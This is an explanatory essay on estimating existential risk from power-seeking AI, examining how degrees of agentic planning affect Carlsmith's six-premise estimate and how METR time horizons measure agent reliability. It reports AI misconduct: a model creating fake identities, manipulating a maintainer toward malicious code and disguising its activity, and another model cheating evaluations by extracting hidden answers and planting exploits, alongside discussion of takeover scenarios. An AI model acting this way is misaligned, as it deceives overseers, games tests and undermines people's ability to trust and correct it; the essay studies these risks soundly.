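# Agentic planning as a matter of degree in estimates of AI catastrophe risk

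## What does the agentic planning premise say, and where does it enter the estimate?

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A few have estimated how likely this is by splitting the argument for it into premises, giving each premise a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. The best-known estimate of this kind is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

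Carlsmith's argument concerns machines that make plans in pursuit of objectives and carry them out. Power, in the form of money, computing resources, influence or the ability to stay switched on, helps with a wide variety of objectives. So a capable planner with faulty objectives might try to get power and keep it from people who want to stop the machine. Philosophers dispute that step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of the step do not establish anything strong enough to support the conclusion, though he too treats Carlsmith's premises as a leading formulation of the argument.

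Real AI systems make and execute plans only partly, and with lapses, so an estimate of the risk from planners needs a way to handle systems that are planners to a degree. How difficult this is depends on where planning enters the argument.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's premises are about "APS systems", meaning systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. The table summarizes each premise under Thorstad's labels, with Carlsmith's 2021 credence (subjective probability) and the running product of the credences. All the premises are about what happens by 2070.

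| Premise | Claim | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
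| 4. Power-Seeking | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do very large damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not update his credences for the individual premises in that note, so the 2021 figures remain the ones to work with. He asks readers to treat these figures as tentative. When he used low-end and high-end guesses for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

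Every credence after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of one claim given that another is true. Probability theorists write P(B | A) for the probability of B given A. The table then rests on this identity:

P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

The identity holds for any six claims, however closely related, so multiplying in this way doesn't require assuming that the premises are independent. But each number has to be a credence conditional on the earlier premises, which is a rather unnatural thing to estimate. The 40% for Disempowerment, for instance, is Carlsmith's credence that AI systems will disempower humanity given that people have built APS systems under strong incentives, that aligned ones were much harder to build, and that misaligned ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. It is not his overall credence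 that AI systems will disempower humanity.

An appendix to the report shows how much a condition can affect a premise's probability. There Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises, leaving out Incentives, and lowers his credence in Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 35% because without strong incentives fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to deploy. If Alignment Difficulty has a 40% chance when incentives are strong, and strong incentives have an 80% chance, then its chance when they are weak must be 15% for the average to be 35% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). Thorstad acknowledges that he drops the conditions when he restates the argument. This is harmless in a paper that examines the premises one by one, but multiplying credences in the unconditional versions would give the right result only if the premises were independent.

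### What makes a system an APS system

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. A system doesn't have to do all of these. Many smaller systems working together can also qualify, as long as they automate the tasks almost fully. Carlsmith includes this condition to pick out systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously.

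Carlsmith defines a system as engaging in agentic planning if it "makes and executes plans" to further its objectives, and bases those plans on models of how the world works. His standard example is ordinary human planning, such as working out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then going, or thinking about the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. In Carlsmith's description, the planner has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses it to select actions whose outcomes score well by some set of criteria. A system meets his definition if it does something close enough to this for people to predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans this way, whatever algorithm it uses.

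AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, passes this test, and so does MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. As far as Carlsmith understood them in 2021, various self-driving cars passed too. A thermostat fails because it does nothing that comes close to using a model of the world to choose among outcomes. Forest fires and balls rolling downhill also fail, even though both tend towards a certain result. He leaves some cases open, such as AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out long and flexible strategies, but he could not tell how far it represents the long-term consequences of its moves and acts on them.

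The definition requires a system to "execute" plans, so generating one is not enough. Suppose someone gives a text predictor such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the opening words of an excellent business plan, and it writes the rest. It does not qualify, because it did not generate the plan in order to select outputs that promote an objective of its own. A system that only produces text can still qualify. Carlsmith allows that one that can only answer questions may count as an agentic planner if it chooses its answers in pursuit of an objective. He also allows that a text predictor might plan internally while it generates its output, and notes that the output alone need not reveal this.

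A system has strategic awareness if the models it uses for planning are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. As a rough test, those models should let the system answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as humans can. AlphaGo plans, but its models cover only the Go board and can't represent power over people, so planning and strategic awareness need to be separate conditions.

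The definition does not require an agentic planner to maximise expected utility, to have long-term or constant objectives, or to plan in all circumstances. An agentic planner can also consist of parts that are not planners. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a company automates the strategic work of its chief executive with four systems. One generates plans, one predicts their effect on earnings, one predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and one breaks them into tasks for further systems. None of the four is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they plan in pursuit of that goal. How agentic a system is therefore depends on what is counted as the system, and an answer for a language model alone may be wrong for the larger system built around it.

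Carlsmith uses "misalignment" only for unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. A trading system that tries to make money but loses it because it misjudged a stock's price has behaved in an unintended way, but it isn't misaligned, because the failure was one of competence. Premise 4 counts only damage from power-seeking caused by faulty objectives, so it excludes any damage an agent does by losing track of its task, however severe. Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous way to separate failures of competence from problems with objectives, and he doubts that doing so will always be easy.

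### Where planning enters the product

Agentic planning enters the estimate as part of the definition of an APS system. None of the six lines in the table asserts that AI systems will be agentic planners, so the product has no separate factor for doubt about that. Premises 1 to 4 are explicitly about APS systems, premise 5 is about power-seeking by those systems, and premise 6 is about the disempowerment that results. "Agentic planning premise" is a convenient name for the part of the definition that all six share, rather than a literal premise.

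A doubt about degree therefore affects several premises. Possibility depends on how much planning a system needs to count as an agentic planner, since a modest amount is presumably easier to build than a large one. Incentives depends on how much planning is useful. Carlsmith gives that premise a 20% chance of failing, mostly because planning and awareness together may not be very useful or necessary for many tasks, and he urges caution about predicting what degree of either a given task will need. He points out that one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether GPT-3-like systems that wrote code planned at all. One of his reasons for doubting Power-Seeking is that the misaligned systems may have limited capabilities and short time horizons, which would keep the damage down. Disempowerment depends on what the systems can do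 against the opposition they meet. Only Catastrophe seems nearly unaffected, though the value of the future would still depend on what the victorious systems did with it.

A weak reading of "agentic planning" makes the first premise easier to satisfy, but it also includes systems that are less likely to try to seize power or to succeed if they try. Carlsmith makes a similar point about capabilities. His condition includes weaker systems, some of which might pose little threat even in aggregate, and he tells readers to keep this in mind when they assign the overall probabilities. The same advice should apply to planning. Someone who raises the first probability because today's agents already plan a little, but leaves the other five unchanged, is multiplying probabilities based on different definitions.

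Carlsmith notes that a system that does not qualify as APS might still seek power in misaligned ways, and that the product of his premises' probabilities excludes such cases. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for all the power-seeking scenarios that do not fit his premises, an adjustment he calls unprincipled. If agentic planning comes in degrees, the threshold a reader chooses determines how much of the risk from partial planners is counted in the 5% and how much in that addition.

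There is a little evidence that forecasts change with how the definition is read. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports credences in the same premises that Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, collected from superforecasters. They were more confident than Carlsmith in the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%), much less confident in the last three (25%, 5% and 40%), and put the overall probability at 1%. One of them submitted two different forecasts, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the two for the public table. This is only one forecaster, and the ambiguity was in awareness rather than planning, but the same person gave two answers from the same evidence because part of the APS definition was unclear.

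Other writers treat agency as a separate premise. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, lists goal-directedness as a precondition alongside capabilities, timelines and situational awareness. She defines it as pursuing goals consistently over long time periods, which is a stronger requirement than Carlsmith's, since his allows a system to plan only some of the time. Listing goal-directedness separately makes it easier to see that it is a matter of degree. One researcher she interviewed thought that the systems of 2023 were "not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking", which treats goal-directedness as a quantity whose level matters for a later step, power-seeking. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post from the research group Convergence, reduces the whole argument to two claims, that transformative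 AI will be agentic and that such agentic systems will seek power. It then concedes that this is too simple, partly because agency and power-seeking both lie on spectrums. Making agency its own premise exposes this problem but does not solve it, because "will be agentic" still has to be either true or false before an estimate can multiply by its probability.

### What Carlsmith says about degree

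Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty but does not build it into his calculation. He writes that similarity to human planning lies on a multi-dimensional spectrum, which depends partly on how sophisticated and flexible a system's models and plans are. Human behaviour also varies along this spectrum. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is closer to a reflex than to a plan, and much of daily life may be more like that than like planning a trip. He adds that calling a behaviour a mere heuristic settles little, since all complex thought consists of many simpler steps. He says strategic awareness clearly comes in degrees too. He considers unclear concepts in this area one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead, and he has since written a more detailed list of conditions for agency.

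His most specific remark on cut-offs concerns advanced capability, where he chose a condition closer to necessary than sufficient for danger. Systems below it are unlikely to be a threat, but many above it may be harmless. He had not heard of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and he doubted that one exists. He does not say the same of planning, but the reason for doubt looks at least as strong there, since planning varies along several dimensions and a system could be high on one and low on another.

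Someone who accepts that agentic planning comes in degrees can keep the estimate in three ways. The first is to set a threshold of agency above which a system counts as an agentic planner, and to assess all six premises for systems above it. The second is to treat agency as a continuous variable, estimate the risk of catastrophe at each level, and average those risks, weighted by the probability of each level. The third is to keep the chain of premises but make the credence in each later premise depend on how agentic the systems turn out to be.

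## What can a planning system have more or less of?

Each of these approaches needs a measure of how agentic a system is, but a system can be "partly agentic" in different ways. It may plan badly, plan well but act mostly out of habit, or abandon its plans halfway. These defects matter at different points in the argument, so it helps to separate them before quantifying them.

### Carlsmith's four conditions

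Carlsmith himself later split agency into four conditions in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), where he asks what an AI would need in order to make a rational choice to take over the world. In a February 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he keeps the list but widens the last condition to cover "rogue" behaviour, meaning any attempt to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways.

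Planning systems differ first in their capability to search over plans, choose among them and execute the choice. A system can fall short at any of these steps. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked language models to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. They recorded how many arrangements a model could think of, how large its errors were in working out a tower's height, and how far its pick was from the best arrangement. When the model had to build the towers, they also recorded how far the result differed from the towers they had asked for. A model could do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Goals also differ in how much planning they demand, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) breaks down into the number of steps, the number of objectives to satisfy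 at once, and the constraints on the solution. Measuring even the capability to plan may therefore take several numbers.

A system that can plan doesn't always do so. Carlsmith therefore adds that planning must drive the behaviour in the case at hand, which he calls planning-driven behaviour. A text predictor completing a business plan can fail this condition. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Dung distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control. A system under goal-directed control evaluates an action by the outcomes it expects, while one under habitual control has learned which actions tend to work in which situations and doesn't represent the outcome at all. A partly planning-driven system would do some of each, perhaps planning how to fix a bug but reporting the result by habit.

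Everitt and colleagues come close to measuring this with a score for how far an agent uses the capabilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

The full-use score is the average the agent would get if it fully used its capabilities. The researchers estimate it from the agent's performance on the subtasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, full use of the agent's capabilities would produce a 19 cm tower, and the agent builds a 17 cm tower. Its goal-directedness is 0.5, because 17 is halfway between 15 and 19. An agent that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the capabilities it has.

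Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, even though no task had more than five blocks. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The scores are weak evidence about current agents because these models are now old and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses. An agent could also make full use of its capabilities by habit, so a high score wouldn't necessarily show that it was planning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing for Carlsmith's condition by looking for plans in an agent's internal activations and comparing them with what the agent does.

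Carlsmith's next condition is "adequate execution coherence". A system has this if it later carries out the plan it chooses now, instead of abandoning it or working against it. His example of a failure is a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't go. An AI agent might follow a plan for an hour but drift to something else by the next day. How much coherence is adequate depends on the plan, since a five-minute errand needs far less than a year-long campaign. Poor execution coherence and lack of skill both make an agent less reliable, and we can't distinguish them from its success rate alone. Everitt and colleagues tried to isolate persistence by making a tower collapse partway through construction and checking whether the model started again.

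The last condition is about which plans the system considers. In 2024 Carlsmith required the search to include a plan for taking over the world, and in 2025 he required only that it include some rogue option. A system needs strategic awareness to meet this condition, because it has to recognise paths to power before it can consider them. But a system with that awareness may still leave such plans out, and Carlsmith describes two ways this can happen. Someone fetching a coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea if it came up. A sociopath without guilt might fail to think of robbing an elderly neighbour, though he would have done it if he had. Only the sociopath has made a mistake by his own standards, and a more thorough search would correct it, so safety that depends on a system overlooking plans it would have carried out probably shrinks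 as planners improve.

A partial case would be a system that considers illicit plans only in some settings, or considers only small ones. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute about Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. During a cyber-security test, the model created fake identities, tried to manipulate a maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It evidently considered plans to deceive people. But it was pursuing the goal of the test, and the incident doesn't show whether it would ever consider a plan to gain large and lasting power.

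In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Carlsmith judged that existing agents already had the planning capability, planning-driven behaviour and execution coherence "at least in weak forms". He found it harder to say whether they considered rogue options. One of his conditions on a system's motives is that the system must care about consequences far enough ahead for power to be useful. This is different from a time horizon measured by the length of task an agent can complete, because an agent might finish a month-long project and care about nothing beyond the deadline.

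Carlsmith calls each of these a prerequisite, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. Suppose one system scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 on the four agency conditions, and another scores 0.75 on each. Both average 0.75, but the first cannot seek power in the way he describes, while the second may be able to.

### Pursuing a goal without seizing every opportunity

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how far a system is from an ideal agent. Her ideal is a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best promotes a particular utility function given its beliefs. She uses "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes toward a goal without being a utility maximiser. Every real agent, including a human, is a pseudo-agent, because exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can do.

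Pseudo-agents lie on something like a spectrum. Grace puts a thermostat at one end, followed by a thermostat with a better algorithm, and then one that also controls the windows intelligently. Far along is a system that takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, which might include upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture or building a mining empire. Systems further along notice and take a wider range of effective opportunities. A system that promotes a goal can be expected to seek power for it only if the system is some distance along the spectrum, because a pseudo-agent can bring about its goal in many circumstances and still pass up an opportunity that would work.

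Grace uses the term "weak pseudo-agents" for systems that make a goal much more likely while acting even less like maximisers than people do. She imagines a robot made of a huge number of IF-THEN rules, such as one that moves the body north when it is in the hallway. The robot might tidy a house very dependably, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, so there is little reason to expect it to find strange new methods or cope with unfamiliar circumstances. It would rank near the top on a measure of agency based on success at housework, yet it fails Carlsmith's requirement that planning drive behaviour. Grace also imagines systems that make strategic plans and business forecasts to keep Walmart profitable, but never try to increase profit by manipulating everyone's brains. These systems do plan, and their limitation is closer to a narrow search, which falls under Carlsmith's last condition.

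Grace suspects that agency varies along more than one dimension. A system's tendency to modify itself to become more coherent seems to her fairly different from its consistency in evaluating options, and calling both "more agentic" hides the difference.

### Where the lists agree and where they part

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose three dimensions of agency that they want regulators to be able to measure and limit directly. These are preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it can proceed without human oversight) and goal persistence (how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its approach if necessary). They propose reading each one from a model's internal activations and adjusting it with its own slider, though they have not yet tested this.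 They suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure could then have high persistence but low rigidity and independence.

Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) lists seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They attribute a little agency even to a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner. Above the simplest cases, they find agency hard to measure on a single scale and treat each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions.

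| Quantity | Carlsmith | Boddy and Joseph | Chai and Railton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at making plans | Agentic planning | – | Planning and self-monitoring |
| Whether planning drives behaviour | Planning-driven behaviour | – | Partly, under decision-making |
| Staying on course | Execution coherence | Goal persistence | Partly, under planning and self-monitoring |
| Considering ways to gain power | Rogue options | – | – |
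| Acting without human help | – | Independent operation | Autonomy |
| Keeping fixed preferences | – | Preference rigidity | – |
| Learning from results | – | – | Learning |

The lists are most similar on sticking to a goal or plan, but even there the match is loose. Goal persistence can involve dropping a failed plan for a better one, while execution coherence concerns the plan the system has already chosen. Carlsmith worries about conflicting priorities, so he would presumably not object to a change of plan that serves the same goal.

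A bigger disagreement is whether skill at planning counts toward agency. Boddy and Joseph deliberately separate agency from intelligence, and complain that benchmarks for agents mix the two. If a developer improved only a model's planning, the model would become more agentic on Carlsmith's list but not on theirs. They do count independence from people, which Carlsmith leaves out of his agency conditions. An agent that asks permission before every step can still be an excellent planner, and its lack of independence affects the risk estimate mainly through deployment and oversight. Only Carlsmith's list mentions power, which fits his aim of explaining power-seeking.

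### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a test has equal numbers of hour-long and month-long tasks. One agent, the short planner, is reliable on the hour-long tasks and nearly useless on the month-long ones. Another, the erratic planner, can make plans of either length but abandons half of them. The figures are invented.

| | Short planner | Erratic planner |
|---|---|---|
| Hour-long tasks completed | 95% | 50% |
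| Month-long tasks completed | 5% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of completing five hour-long tasks out of five | 77% | 3% |
| Chance of completing at least one month-long task out of five | 23% | 97% |

The last two rows assume that each attempt is independent of the others (0.95⁵ = 77%, for example, and 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%).

A company that needs five routine jobs done would want the short planner and would probably reject the erratic one. So the erratic planner's defect counts mainly against the Incentives premise. People who can easily check its work may still use it, since they could run it several times and keep the successes.

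The short planner's defect makes Power-Seeking and Disempowerment less likely, because doing a trillion dollars of damage by seizing power probably takes more than an hour of planning and execution, and so does keeping that power. The erratic planner is less reassuring on these two premises. If it wanted power, considered ways to get it, and could try repeatedly without alerting anyone, one success in five might be enough. Those are large assumptions, and a failed attempt could well alert people. But the erratic planner is as safe as the short one here only if those assumptions are false.

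The shared average of 50% doesn't show these differences, and it depends on the mix of tasks. If 80% of the tasks took an hour, the short planner would average 77% and the erratic one 50%. If 80% took a month, the short planner would average 23%, below the erratic one's 50%.

### When one scale is enough

According to Dung, one system can be called more agentic than another without weighting the dimensions if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. Neither of the two agents above meets this condition relative to the other. Even when a system does meet it, the result is only a ranking, and estimating risk also requires knowing how much difference the extra agency makes.

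A single scale is also reasonable if the dimensions rise and fall together in the systems being compared, which is an empirical question. Dung thinks most of his dimensions are conceptually independent but expects advanced planning to go along with general intelligence. Everitt and colleagues found that a model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across their tasks, which is some support for giving that one component a single score. But goal-directedness differed from task performance, so a success rate can't be used as a measure of it.

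A score is good enough for a premise if we should have the same credence in that premise for any two systems with the same score. It is good enough for a chain of premises only if it is good enough for every premise in it. The average in the example isn't good enough for either Incentives or Power-Seeking.

A profile can also hide differences if its entries are too coarse. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) scores each element of agency 0, ½ or 1. An element can get a ½ for several reasons, including being optional or not carrying over between episodes. A system that plans only when the user switches planning on could therefore get the same score as one that loses its plan at the end of every session, though only the second is unable to carry a plan through several sessions.

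Each added dimension also requires guessing more conditional credences, so a dimension is worth adding only if it would change someone's credence in at least one premise. Separate success rates for short and long plans would do so, as would some measure of whether the system considers ways to gain power.

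## How reliable are AI agents, and on what scale?

Most of the evidence on how an agent's success depends on task length comes from METR, an organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, though the agent itself usually finishes several times faster. It reports an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time, and its 80% time horizon, which is the length it completes four times out of five.

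### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. The researchers paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each one. They ran each agent about eight times per task, scored each task as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve to the agent's results:

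P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same formula gives 80%.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon about 3 hours. METR gives only a lower bound for the 50% horizon because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Measurement was already difficult with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR put at 12 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the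 hardest tasks in the suite, which left few that could show the limits of its abilities. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy".

METR published a larger update in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The Mythos figures come from the older suite,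 whose tasks a program can score, so they provide little evidence about how models perform on work that requires judgment.

Horizons may also overstate how well agents do in an ordinary job. METR uses self-contained, well-specified tasks and compares the agent with someone like a new hire who lacks context. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's own 80% horizon on internal research work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam considers the chart misleading about AI's current abilities as well as its future growth, partly because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that can be scored mechanically.

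Even on METR's tasks, increasing the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

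### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face.

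| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

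How a risk estimate should score runs in which the agent cheated depends on the premise. A company that wants working software gains nothing from an agent that copies the answer key, so cheating should count as failure when assessing Incentives. For Power-Seeking, though, an agent that finds an unforeseen exploit and uses it against instructions has shown some of the relevant ability, which is hidden if the run is scored as a failure. Scoring the run as a success credits the model with the difficulty of the task it avoided, and breaking a test may be much easier than doing 270 hours of work, so neither score measures how good the model is at finding exploits.

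### The constant-hazard model

METR's curve shows how agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer, but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however far it has got, where a minute again means a minute of human working time. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, this chance is called the hazard rate.

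If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t without failing is e^(−λt). This chance is 50% when t = ln 2 / λ, which is therefore the 50% horizon h. Substituting h for λ gives

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon is thus a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. An agent with a one-day half-life has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

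horizon at p = h × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon should then be 0.32h, the 90% horizon 0.15h and the 99% horizon 0.0145h. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by about ten.

METR measured a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than this. Ord noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and considered this close enough to 0.32 given the noise. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the models they tested, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. For Mythos Preview the ratio is at most about 0.19.

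A modest difference in ratio matters a great deal at the extremes. The table below assumes Mythos horizons of exactly 16 and 3 hours and compares Ord's formula, which uses only the 50% horizon, with METR's type of curve, which can pass through both horizons (β = 0.83). The calculations are illustrative, and 160 hours is far outside the range METR considers reliable.

| | Constant hazard | Curve through both horizons |
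|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 50% horizon | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 13% |

The fitted curve gives the agent a lower chance of success on short tasks than the constant-hazard model does, but a much higher chance of completing a month of work. Someone who estimates risk from the 50% horizon alone could therefore overestimate the agent's reliability on routine work and underestimate its chance of carrying out a long plan. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which could help choose between the curves for short tasks. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

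### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their hazard rates decline as a task goes on (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Other analysts had fitted curves that allow the hazard to change, and these also seemed to show a decline.

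Zhao argued in a November 2026 paper that success curves can't support this conclusion, because they compare different tasks. Ord had mentioned the problem in a 2025 footnote. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The hazard is constant within every task. Yet 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, while only 7% of those still going after ten hours fail in the eleventh. The hazard seems to fall only because nearly all the attempts still going by then are on easy tasks.

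Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Under a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty. In the example above, both one-hour runs have a 56% chance of succeeding together, the same as the single two-hour run. The pair would succeed more often if the hazard rose during each task, and the long run would succeed more often if the hazard fell, because its second hour would be safer than a fresh first hour.

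Zhao applied this comparison to METR's run-by-run data and found no model for which the results clearly favoured a falling hazard. For the five best models in METR's original suite, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. Results from the newer suite were less stable. The evidence pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test with runs from separate batches, but for none of ten models when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on.

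These results rest on assumptions that Zhao says can't be verified from the data. Repeated runs of the same task must be independent of each other, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must not change with length. Interpreting the result as a fact about what happens during a task also requires assuming that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Otherwise, the apparent rise might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Settling this would require running the same task at several lengths.

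Which explanation is right doesn't matter much for predicting average success on more tasks like METR's, because the fitted curve already describes that average. It matters when someone applies the curve to a different kind of task. If hazard really falls, an agent that has survived the first week of any plan is more likely to finish it. If the curve only reflects a mixture, the 13% in the table above might consist of long tasks that happen to suit the agent, and a plan to gain power over people need not be one of them.

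### Errors and recovery

A common shortcut for estimating an agent's chance of completing a plan is to divide the plan into N steps, give each a success probability p, and multiply to get p^N. This assumes that one mistake makes the whole plan fail, so an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps would complete 37% of hundred-step plans.

Suppose the agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do lasting damage. A step now fails for good with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), so the chance of completing the plan becomes

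(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^N

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 99% and recovers from a share r = 80% of its errors, both invented figures, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 82%, up from 37% without recovery. Recovery of this kind makes the half-life about five times longer, but the hazard is still constant. Ord's half-life already includes recovery, because it is fitted to success on whole tasks. Measuring errors on isolated steps and then multiplying exaggerates the chance of failure, because it leaves recovery out.

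Multiplying per-step success rates also gives the wrong answer when mistakes cluster. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten an agent gets all 100 steps right, and in the tenth it adopts a false belief after step 18 and gets every later step wrong. Its average success rate per step is 91.8%, which implies that it would complete about 0.02% of its plans (0.918^100), but it actually completes 90%.

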